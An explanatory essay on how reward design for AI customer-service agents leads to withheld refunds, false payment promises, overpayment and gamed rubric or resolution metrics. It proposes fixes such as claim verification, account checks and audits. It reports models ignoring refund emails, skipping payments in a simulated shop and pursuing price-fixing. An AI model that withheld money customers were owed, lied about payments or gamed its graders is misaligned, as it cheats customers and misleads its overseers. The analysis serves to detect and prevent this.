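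Even small savings changed how some models treated customers. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and text, since it saw no clear penalty. It had little reason to expect one, because every email that agents sent to management got the same automatic reply and no one ever stepped in. A real shop would face bank disputes, bad reviews and perhaps a regulator. But these consequences come later, so a company that trains an agent only on the day's spending and an instant survey also leaves them out.

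These results may not fully apply to real customers, because the models often identified their setting as a simulation. Opus 4.6 wrote of "in-game time". In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 justified skipping a payment on the grounds that the customers were simulated. Someone who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest at work, and a model told to win a game may likewise behave differently outside it. I give that defence some weight, but Fable 5's behaviour makes it harder to accept in full. It called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then pursued it later in the same run. It also refused to commit insurance fraud when testers pushed it to, so it still kept to some ethical limits in a setting it had identified as simulated.

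General safety tests may not reveal the problem either. Anthropic rated Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated behaviour audit, but the same model paid customers $8.54. The audit covers a wide range of conduct, while the vending test gives the model one strong incentive for a year. A company needs to test its agent with the goal it will have in use and with customers who are owed money.

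By contrast, an older Claude model running the office shop in Project Vend gave away stock and discounts, even though it also had instructions to make a profit. Claude World quotes Andon Labs as asking what happens when developers move from training helpful assistants to training models to achieve goals. That change could explain why newer models hold on to their money, but the two tests also had different kinds of customers. The office customers were real people who kept pushing for discounts in a chat, while the vending customers were simulated and a model could ignore their emails.

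### Complaints from real customers

Surveys show that many people get little from automated customer service, but they don't show how often it denies them a refund. *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) cites a report by the survey company Qualtrics in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, four times the failure rate for AI use in general. Those failures could include withheld refunds, but they could just as easily be unrelated problems, such as a chatbot misunderstanding a question about opening hours.

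The same article quotes Carmen Smith, a Californian who told CNBC that she hates these chatbots, but hers is a single complaint and isn't about refunds. Small blames the companies more than the technology, and argues that a chatbot will put savings ahead of customers if its owner does. The vending results make that plausible, though they can't show how many companies put savings first.

In 2023 the CFPB, the American regulator for consumer finance, reviewed banks' chatbots. The ten largest commercial banks all used one, and about 37% of the US population had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022. The regulator concluded that chatbots could help with basic questions but became less effective as problems grew more complex. Disputed refunds are often complex, so chatbots may serve customers with money at stake worst. However, many of these systems followed simple fixed rules in 2022, and failing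 to understand a claim is a different problem from having learned to resist it.

### What the law already requires

Whether a refund is an entitlement or goodwill depends partly on where the customer lives. Australian law gives buyers automatic guarantees, for example that goods are of acceptable quality. If a product has a major failure, the customer, not the business, chooses between a refund and a replacement. The business's terms cannot remove these rights, and misleading customers about them is unlawful. An agent trained to offer store credit first could therefore break the law.

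In the EU and the UK, a customer who tells the shop before ordering that delivery by a certain date is essential can cancel if the order hasn't arrived by then, and the shop must refund her. The shop may therefore owe a full refund for the wedding suit that arrives after the wedding, even though refunding it looked like unusual generosity. For most online purchases there, the buyer also has 14 days to change her mind.

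American federal law is narrower. Under a Federal Trade Commission rule, a seller who cannot ship an online order on time must let the customer choose between accepting the delay and getting a refund. The rule applies to the shipping date, so it may not help a customer whose parcel shipped on time but was delayed by the courier. A refund for the same late order can therefore be a legal right in one country and at the seller's discretion in another, and an agent that serves both countries needs to know which applies.

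Some laws also limit how long a company can keep customers with an automated system. California's 15-minute rule on reaching a person begins in January 2027. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires marketplaces and other online platforms to offer users a means of contact that isn't fully automated, although it doesn't cover every shop. These rules make it harder for companies to tire customers out, but they help less if the person who answers has the same instructions to save money or has no authority to pay.

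### Taking entitlements out of the cost term

The remedy is to charge the agent only for goodwill, and to penalise unpaid entitlements and false statements separately. One possible reward is

S − λ × g − μ × u − φ × f

where g is the goodwill paid in dollars, u is the money the company owes but has not paid, f is the number of false statements, and μ and φ set the size of the two new penalties. The table applies this to the customer who is legally owed $30, with λ and μ at 0.01 and φ at 0.5. A store credit doesn't count towards the money she is owed.

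| Response | All concessions count as cost | Only goodwill counts as cost | With both new penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the refund | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gives a $5 credit instead | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Apologises and pays nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Promises the refund and never pays | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Removing entitlements from the cost makes the refund score higher than the credit or the apology. The false promise still ties with the real refund, because the customer is equally pleased with both when she rates them and the agent no longer saves anything by withholding the money. The penalties give the agent a reason to pay by making the false promise score lower.

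Even with a numerical penalty for underpaying customers, an agent could still score higher by underpaying them if it is persuasive enough to keep them happy without the money they are owed. When records show what a customer is owed, it is safer for the payment software to pay that amount automatically, whatever the agent has said. The agent can then explain the payment and negotiate only over goodwill compensation.

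False statements need their own penalty because they also raise the reward when the company owes nothing. For an ordinary late order with λ at 0.01, the credit gets a reward of 0.65 and a false promise of a refund gets 0.80, so the expected penalty has to exceed 0.15. If a checker catches only a quarter of false statements, φ has to be above 0.60. With the table's value of 0.5, training would still favour the false promise.

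The checker also needs a definition of lying, since an agent can be wrong without trying to mislead anyone. When Andon Labs judged what models told their suppliers, it counted a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. A company could use a similar test for refunds. "Your refund is on its way" would count as a lie if the agent's record shows no payment, and "you have no right to a refund" would count as one if the terms in its instructions grant a refund. The test would miss an agent that avoids looking up the order, so developers should also require a lookup before any refusal.

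Instructions can also help, and they are easy to change. TechRepublic recommends that companies use the agent's operating instructions to forbid it from refusing valid remedies. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, where a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. That test wasn't about refunds, and an agent under strong pressure to save money may follow such an instruction less reliably.

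The hardest part is deciding what the company owes. A shop's records can prove that a parcel was late, but perhaps not that a fault in a washing machine is "major". Training can also bias the agent's decision. An agent rewarded for pleasing customers may label goodwill as a damage refund, as discussed earlier, while one rewarded for saving money may treat a damaged item as a customer's change of mind. Someone other than the agent therefore has to classify the cases, or at least check a sample of the agent's classifications.

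### When refusal is right

A company still doesn't have to pay everyone who asks, because some claims are false and honest customers end up paying for them through higher prices or stricter terms. An agent that gives in to every confident demand also favours insistent customers over those in need. If developers penalise every refusal as under-compensation, they will make the agent over-generous again, so the penalty should apply only when the customer's claim was sound.

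Checking claims also harms honest customers, and ordinary accounts can hide this. Suppose 9 in 100 claims for a $60 item are false, the rate retailers estimate for returns, and a human review costs $4. Reviewing all 100 costs $400 and saves $540 if the reviewer catches every false claim. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly refuses one in twenty of the 91 honest customers. The company then keeps about $273 more and records savings of $813, about a third of which it owes to those customers. A manager who judges reviewers or an AI agent by the total amount they refuse will therefore count wrongful refusals as successes.

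The same review of a claim for an $18 mug would cost more than it saves, so the shop would do better to pay small claims promptly and look closely only at people who make them repeatedly.

When a refusal is justified, the agent should refuse openly, say which condition the claim fails to meet and what evidence would change the decision, and offer a way to reach a person. The customer may still rate the chat 1, but she knows the decision and can dispute the charge with her bank right away. Bonnie, the customer with the expired Snickers bar, was left waiting for $3.50 that the agent had already decided not to send.

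## Measures that can replace or check the satisfaction score

A customer who believes a false promise of a refund gives the same rating as one who receives the refund. Developers can avoid rewarding the agent equally in both cases by basing the reward on something other than the customer's opinion, such as whether the agent's statements match the company's records.

### Rewarding claims that the records support

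The most detailed example comes from a bank's referral programme, which pays customers a bonus for inviting friends. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) used old replies by human agents to train an AI agent to answer questions about these bonuses. They didn't want the model just to copy the replies, because human agents can see records that the AI agent can't. If a human agent looks up a payment date and tells the customer, a model that imitates the reply without seeing the date learns to make dates up.

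The language model GPT-5.2 split each old reply into separate factual claims and looked for support for each one. For example, "Your friend's application went through, and the bonus arrives within 30 days" contains two claims, the first to be checked against the customer's record and the second against a written rule. The checker found full support for 74.8% of the 8,680 claims in 2,760 replies, but only 54.8% of replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the unresolved claims depended on missing or incomplete customer records. Others revealed unwritten rules, which editors then added. On 100 test examples, the checker found 90% of the gaps in support, but about a third of its alarms were false.

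The supported claims then became part of the reward:

R = min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7c) + r) × w₁ × w₂

Here p (precision) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence the agent looked up in that conversation supports what it says. The coverage score, c, measures how much of the human agent's verified information the answer includes, and is normally lower if the answer is a poor match with what the customer wanted. The term r adds up to 0.2 for consulting the relevant rules. The factor w₁ falls from 1 towards 0.4 as the agent breaks more response rules, for example by revealing another person's bonus, and w₂ penalises overlong or malformed output.

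Suppose an answer covers half of the verified information, gets no lookup bonus and breaks no rules. If all its claims are supported, p is 1 and the reward is 1 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.65. If it adds an invented payment date and p falls to 0.5, the reward halves to about 0.33.

Stoianov and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B model on 4,270 past conversations, with eight attempts at each. From each attempt's reward they subtracted the average for the eight, but they didn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids inflating tiny differences between attempts. They then used 500 other conversations to compare the result with imitation.

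| Model | Text answers with a flagged error | Responses that matched the customer's intent | Conversations that got a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 71.7% |
| Trained to imitate rewritten human replies | 23.7% | 55.2% | 74.6% |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Trained with the claim-level reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

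The agent trained with the claim-level reward had the fewest flagged errors per answer, but it matched the customer's intent 8.9 percentage points less often than the agent trained to imitate GPT-5.5. The error rates also overstate the gain in accuracy, because the agent trained on claims answered many more customers. As a share of all conversations, flagged answers fell only from about 8.2% to 7.6%. The extra answers may explain some of the drop in intent matching, since answering a customer who has asked for a human counts as a miss.

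Earlier versions of the reward show how an agent can exploit its parts. Rewarding precision alone made the agent evasive, and it matched the customer's intent in only 61.8% of cases. Rewarding coverage alone made it add unsupported statements freely, and 76.7% of its answers had a flagged error. When the researchers combined the two, the agent almost stopped consulting the rules, so they added the lookup bonus. Doubling that bonus raised the error rate from 26.7% to 30.7%.

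In a nine-day live trial, experts found critical errors in 0.9% of reviewed conversations with the claim-trained agent and 3.1% of those with the agent that imitated GPT-5.5. Despite its lower intent match in the offline test, the claim-trained agent also closed slightly more conversations without a human agent, 84.4% against 82.2%.

The bank then tested the new agent for eight days against its old scripted bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The share of conversations closed without a human agent rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and the share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Experts found errors in 9.3% of the interactions they reviewed, down from 25.9%. Average satisfaction fell from 4.45 to 4.38 out of 5, but the difference was not statistically significant and only about one customer in ten answered the survey. Ratings alone would have given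 a manager no reason to switch. The test compared two complete systems, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the reward.

This agent could look things up but couldn't issue payments, so the study doesn't show how the reward would affect compensation. The reward should discourage an agent from saying "I've sent your refund" when the records show no payment. But an agent that refunds a whole $48 order because of one broken $18 mug, and says so truthfully, has made a supported claim. If past human agents were lenient, their verified statements about credits could even teach the new agent to be lenient. A claim-level reward therefore still needs a cost term or firm payment limits.

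### Checking the account afterwards

In the broken mug case, developers can also check what the agent did to the customer's account. *SpeechGym* (2026) trains voice agents with the scoring program from τ²-bench. The program carries out the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's database. Depending on the task, it also checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information and used the right commands. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the program multiplies the scores, so one failure makes the reward zero.

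If the correct result is an $18 refund, an agent gets no reward for refunding $48 or for refusing to pay. The reward therefore discourages overpayment and underpayment equally. A satisfaction score with a cost penalty does this only if developers set the penalty well.

As mentioned earlier, an agent can pass a task by doing nothing if the correct response is to refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that never did anything passed 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks in the original τ-bench. If a task only required the reply to include a short text such as "4", an agent could pass by sending the customer all the data it had. Since March 2026, τ²-bench has also used a language model to check statements about the conversation in some retail tasks. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh* (2026), only 40 of the 114 retail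 tasks contain such statements, and the airline checks haven't changed.

With only a single score at the end, the agent also has little guidance about which step went wrong. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) adds rewards for individual steps but gives none for looking up information, because lookups didn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. An agent rewarded for each lookup could collect rewards without helping anyone.

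The larger difficulty is that someone has to know the correct result in advance, which is rarely possible for goodwill compensation. In those cases, the best a company can do is accept a range, such as $0 to $5, and use another measure to judge the amount chosen.

### Scoring against written principles

Written criteria can cover things that an account check misses, such as whether the agent explained a refusal. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) describes a service agent trained with such criteria. One language model uses company policy and sample replies to write weighted criteria for the case, and another judges which ones the agent has met. Gao and colleagues used a simpler version at Meituan, with the same four principles for every reply.

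A list for the broken mug might give 3 points for checking the order, 2 for explaining the amount and 5 for not paying more than the mug cost. An agent that does all three earns 10 points, while one that checks, explains and refunds $48 earns 5. Without the last criterion, both agents would get full marks.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how models exploit such lists. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models recheck the results. At intervals during training, they calculated what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met was rejected by all three models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

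Stronger and weaker judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They passed answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for things the answer implied but didn't state, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A service agent could get credit for "checks the order and explains the refund" by explaining the refund well without checking the order.

A better judge can't make up for a list of criteria that omits something important. Even when a model was trained with the strong judge, leading models preferred its answers when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise. A list for service agents that covers whether they offer a remedy but not its size would have a similar fault, which training would tend to exploit.

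*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds flattery, self-praise and padding to the known ways to inflate such judges' scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a partial remedy by leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that an agent can't rely on one template. A company that tried this should probably keep the overpayment criterion at every step, since without it the agent isn't penalized for overpaying.

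### Asking the customer later

Developers could also keep the rating but collect it after the customer has seen the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping assistants on ratings given at the end of a chat, and others on ratings given after the simulated customer had learned something about how the purchase turned out. They then tested both kinds on 200 people, who chose products with hidden features in an imaginary shop.

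One of the two assistants had learned to exaggerate what products could do. At the end of the chat, people rated it 3.74 and the other 3.69. After they found out whether the product met their requirements, they rated the exaggerating assistant 2.65 and the other 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the exaggerating assistant and 23% for the other.

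A shop could ask for the rating a week after the chat, when the customer knows whether her refund has arrived. This would expose false promises but do little about overpayment, since a customer who received $30 she wasn't owed will probably still be pleased a week later.

### Resolution rate and silence

Resolution rate seems closer than the satisfaction score to what a company wants, and some vendors charge by it. Intercom bills $0.99 for each case that its agent, Fin, resolves. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a resolution is *confirmed* if the customer writes something like "that helped", and *assumed* if the customer leaves without asking for more help, which includes not replying for 24 hours after Fin's last answer.

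If a frustrated customer leaves, her case therefore counts as resolved unless Fin detects her frustration and passes her to a human agent. A case can also count as resolved when a human agent steps in after Fin has answered, if the customer hasn't asked for more help. As safeguards, Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation with the problem, and doesn't charge if she never replies to a clarifying question. The first safeguard may miss a customer who gives up on the chat and phones instead.

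Zendesk, another vendor of customer service software, waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation. If the model rates the agent's handling of the request as satisfactory, the case counts as a "verified" resolution. Otherwise it counts as "contained". Zendesk bills only for verified cases, but since May the resolution rate on a company's dashboard has included both, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified and 200 are contained, the reported rate rises from 40% to 60% without any change in the service.

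Most resolutions may be assumed from a customer's silence rather than confirmed by the customer. Kapture's *Reward Hacking* (2026) mentions one company where confirmed resolutions made up 6% to 7% of volume and assumed ones nearly 60%, so about nine in ten resolutions were assumed. The figures come from a forum post, and Kapture sells software for auditing agents, so they show only that such a split is possible.

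Research on human-staffed chats gives a better reason for caution. In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied customers who leave a chat without telling anyone, which makes it hard to know whether they got help or gave up. *Closing the Service* (2026) reports that the share of customers who do this is often above 20%.

Counting silence as resolution can inflate the resolution rate, as a hypothetical example shows. An agent handles 1,000 chats and solves 600 problems. Of the 600 customers it helped, 60 say thanks and 540 say nothing. Of the other 400, 200 ask for more help and 200 give up silently. The reported resolution rate is 80%, although the agent solved only 60% of the problems. If the agent becomes more tiresome and 100 of the customers who asked for more help give up instead, the reported rate rises to 90%.

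Training on this rate could therefore teach an agent to wear customers down. It could also teach it to be too generous, because customers seldom ask for more help after a full refund. Counting only the resolutions that customers confirm stops rewarding the agent when customers go silent, but it could still reward an undeserved refund, because customers naturally say "thanks" for those too.

### Finding over-generosity behind a healthy score

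A company can detect much of the problem by reporting goodwill per case next to satisfaction. It should divide the full cost of goodwill by all cases, including those where the agent gave nothing, and count promises the company will have to honour. Suppose a new version of an agent raises satisfaction from 72% to 75% and goodwill from $3.00 to $4.80 a case. The company is paying

$1.80 ÷ 0.03 = $60

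for each additional satisfied customer. That is worthwhile only if such a customer brings in more than $60 of extra future margin. The same records can show when the agent first offers goodwill, the timing measure in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, so managers can see whether a rise comes from larger payments or more hasty ones.

Companies can also compare the AI with human agents, but only on similar cases, because they often give the AI the easier ones.

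| Type of complaint | AI: cases | AI: goodwill per case | Humans: cases | Humans: goodwill per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | $3 | 300 | $2 |
| Serious | 100 | $12 | 700 | $10 |
| All | 1,000 | $3.90 | 1,000 | $7.60 |

The AI looks about half as generous as human agents overall, but it pays more than they do for both kinds of complaint. In practice the company would also need to match cases by order value, fault and customer history. It should count each concession against whoever first handled the case, because otherwise an agent could lower its recorded concessions by passing its most expensive customers to humans. Human agents are also an imperfect standard, since they may have been too generous themselves.

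Reviewing a random sample against company policy can show whether payments were justified. Reviewers need the account records as well as the conversation, and should sort each case into money owed and paid, permitted goodwill, forbidden goodwill, or money owed but not paid. The procedure that Stoianov and colleagues describe for checking answers would also suit payments. Five trained assessors reviewed each case without knowing which system had handled it, and an error counted only if at least three of them chose the same category.

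If 12 payments in a random sample of 400 break company policy, the estimated rate is 3%, give or take about 1.7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a serious problem but not a small increase, so the company should also review all unusually large payments.

An audit can have the same faults as the measure it is meant to check. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a scoring rule under which the reviewing model must not mark an agent down if the customer shows no dissatisfaction at the end of the call. A reviewer who applied that rule to refunds would approve nearly every overpayment.

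Repeat claims are a slower warning sign. A customer who comes back about the *same* broken mug probably didn't get her problem solved, while one who reports a new broken item every month may have learned that claims bring compensation. The company should count these two kinds of claim separately. Comparing repeat claims between customers who received goodwill and those who didn't can mislead, as it did with the angry and calm customers.

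### A randomised goodwill test

Random assignment solves that problem and can also show whether goodwill compensation earns back its cost. The test should measure purchases rather than customers' stated intention to buy again, because *AI Apology* (2024), a research review, reports that compensation strongly raises stated intention.

Suppose a shop wants to know whether a $5 credit for late delivery is worthwhile. It pays all customers what they are owed and apologizes to them, then also gives the credit to a randomly chosen half. The payment software, not the agent, should make the assignment. Each customer should stay in the same group for later complaints, so that the test also measures how receiving credits affects later claims. The shop then records purchases, credits used and new claims for everyone, including people who never answer a survey.

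The number of customers needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who buy again in the two groups. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If 40% of customers normally buy again within 90 days and the credit raises this to 42%, then

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2436) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 9,500

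so the shop needs about 19,000 customers in total. If the credit raises the share by only one percentage point, it needs about 38,000 in each group. The smaller effect may be more realistic, given that Uber's coupons changed riders' spending by only about 1%.

Detecting an effect also doesn't show that the credit is profitable. If the credit costs the shop an average of $3 per customer, a two-point rise in the return rate breaks even when each additional returning customer brings in $150 of margin. With 9,500 customers in each group, a two-point estimate has a margin of error of about ±1.4 points, so the break-even margin could be anywhere from about $90 to $500. Any extra claims the credit encourages would push it higher. A large shop can keep the test running until the range narrows, but a small one may have to settle for a low cap and regular audits.

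### Keeping satisfaction as a check

Satisfaction scores are still useful alongside these measures. A falling score can be a sign of rudeness, confusing answers or a policy that customers hate. The score is more informative when the agent hasn't been trained to raise it, because the agent hasn't learned which gestures produce a 5, and a high rating is therefore more likely to reflect good service.

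The bank's referral agent shows how such a check can work. Its average satisfaction score was 4.38 during the live test and between 4.08 and 4.10 over four weeks afterwards. Stoianov and colleagues caution that the mix of customers may have changed, so the fall doesn't prove that the agent got worse, but it gives the bank a good reason to read some of the low-rated conversations. An agent trained on ratings might have found a way to keep the score up while any underlying problem continued.

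Even when the satisfaction score isn't used in training, choosing between versions of an agent by that score creates some pressure toward generosity, because a more generous version can score higher. Anthropic describes Intercom comparing even minor changes to Fin with the live version on satisfaction and other measures. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* promotes a new model by citing a rise in one client's resolution rate from 68% to 75%, and Intercom's *Fin's CX Model Suite* credits the next version with 8.6% more confirmed resolutions. Both figures may well reflect better service, but neither includes the cost of concessions.

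Selection is weaker than training because it involves far fewer comparisons. The bank's training run scored about 82,000 attempts, while a team might compare ten versions of an agent. But the effect can build up over repeated rounds. Suppose ten versions solve problems equally well, and their satisfaction scores differ only because some are more generous, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest scorer will be about 1.5 points above the average. If the team runs three more rounds, each time picking the highest scorer from ten new variations of the last winner that differ by as much as the first ten did, the score will have risen about 6 points in total through generosity alone.

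A company can reduce this pressure by using the satisfaction score only to reject versions of the agent that score clearly below the current one. It can then choose among the rest by errors, repeat contacts and the cost of goodwill relative to what it earns back. Goodwill spending per case can't be the only target, because the cheapest version may be withholding refunds, so the company also needs to count money that audits find it owed customers but didn't pay.
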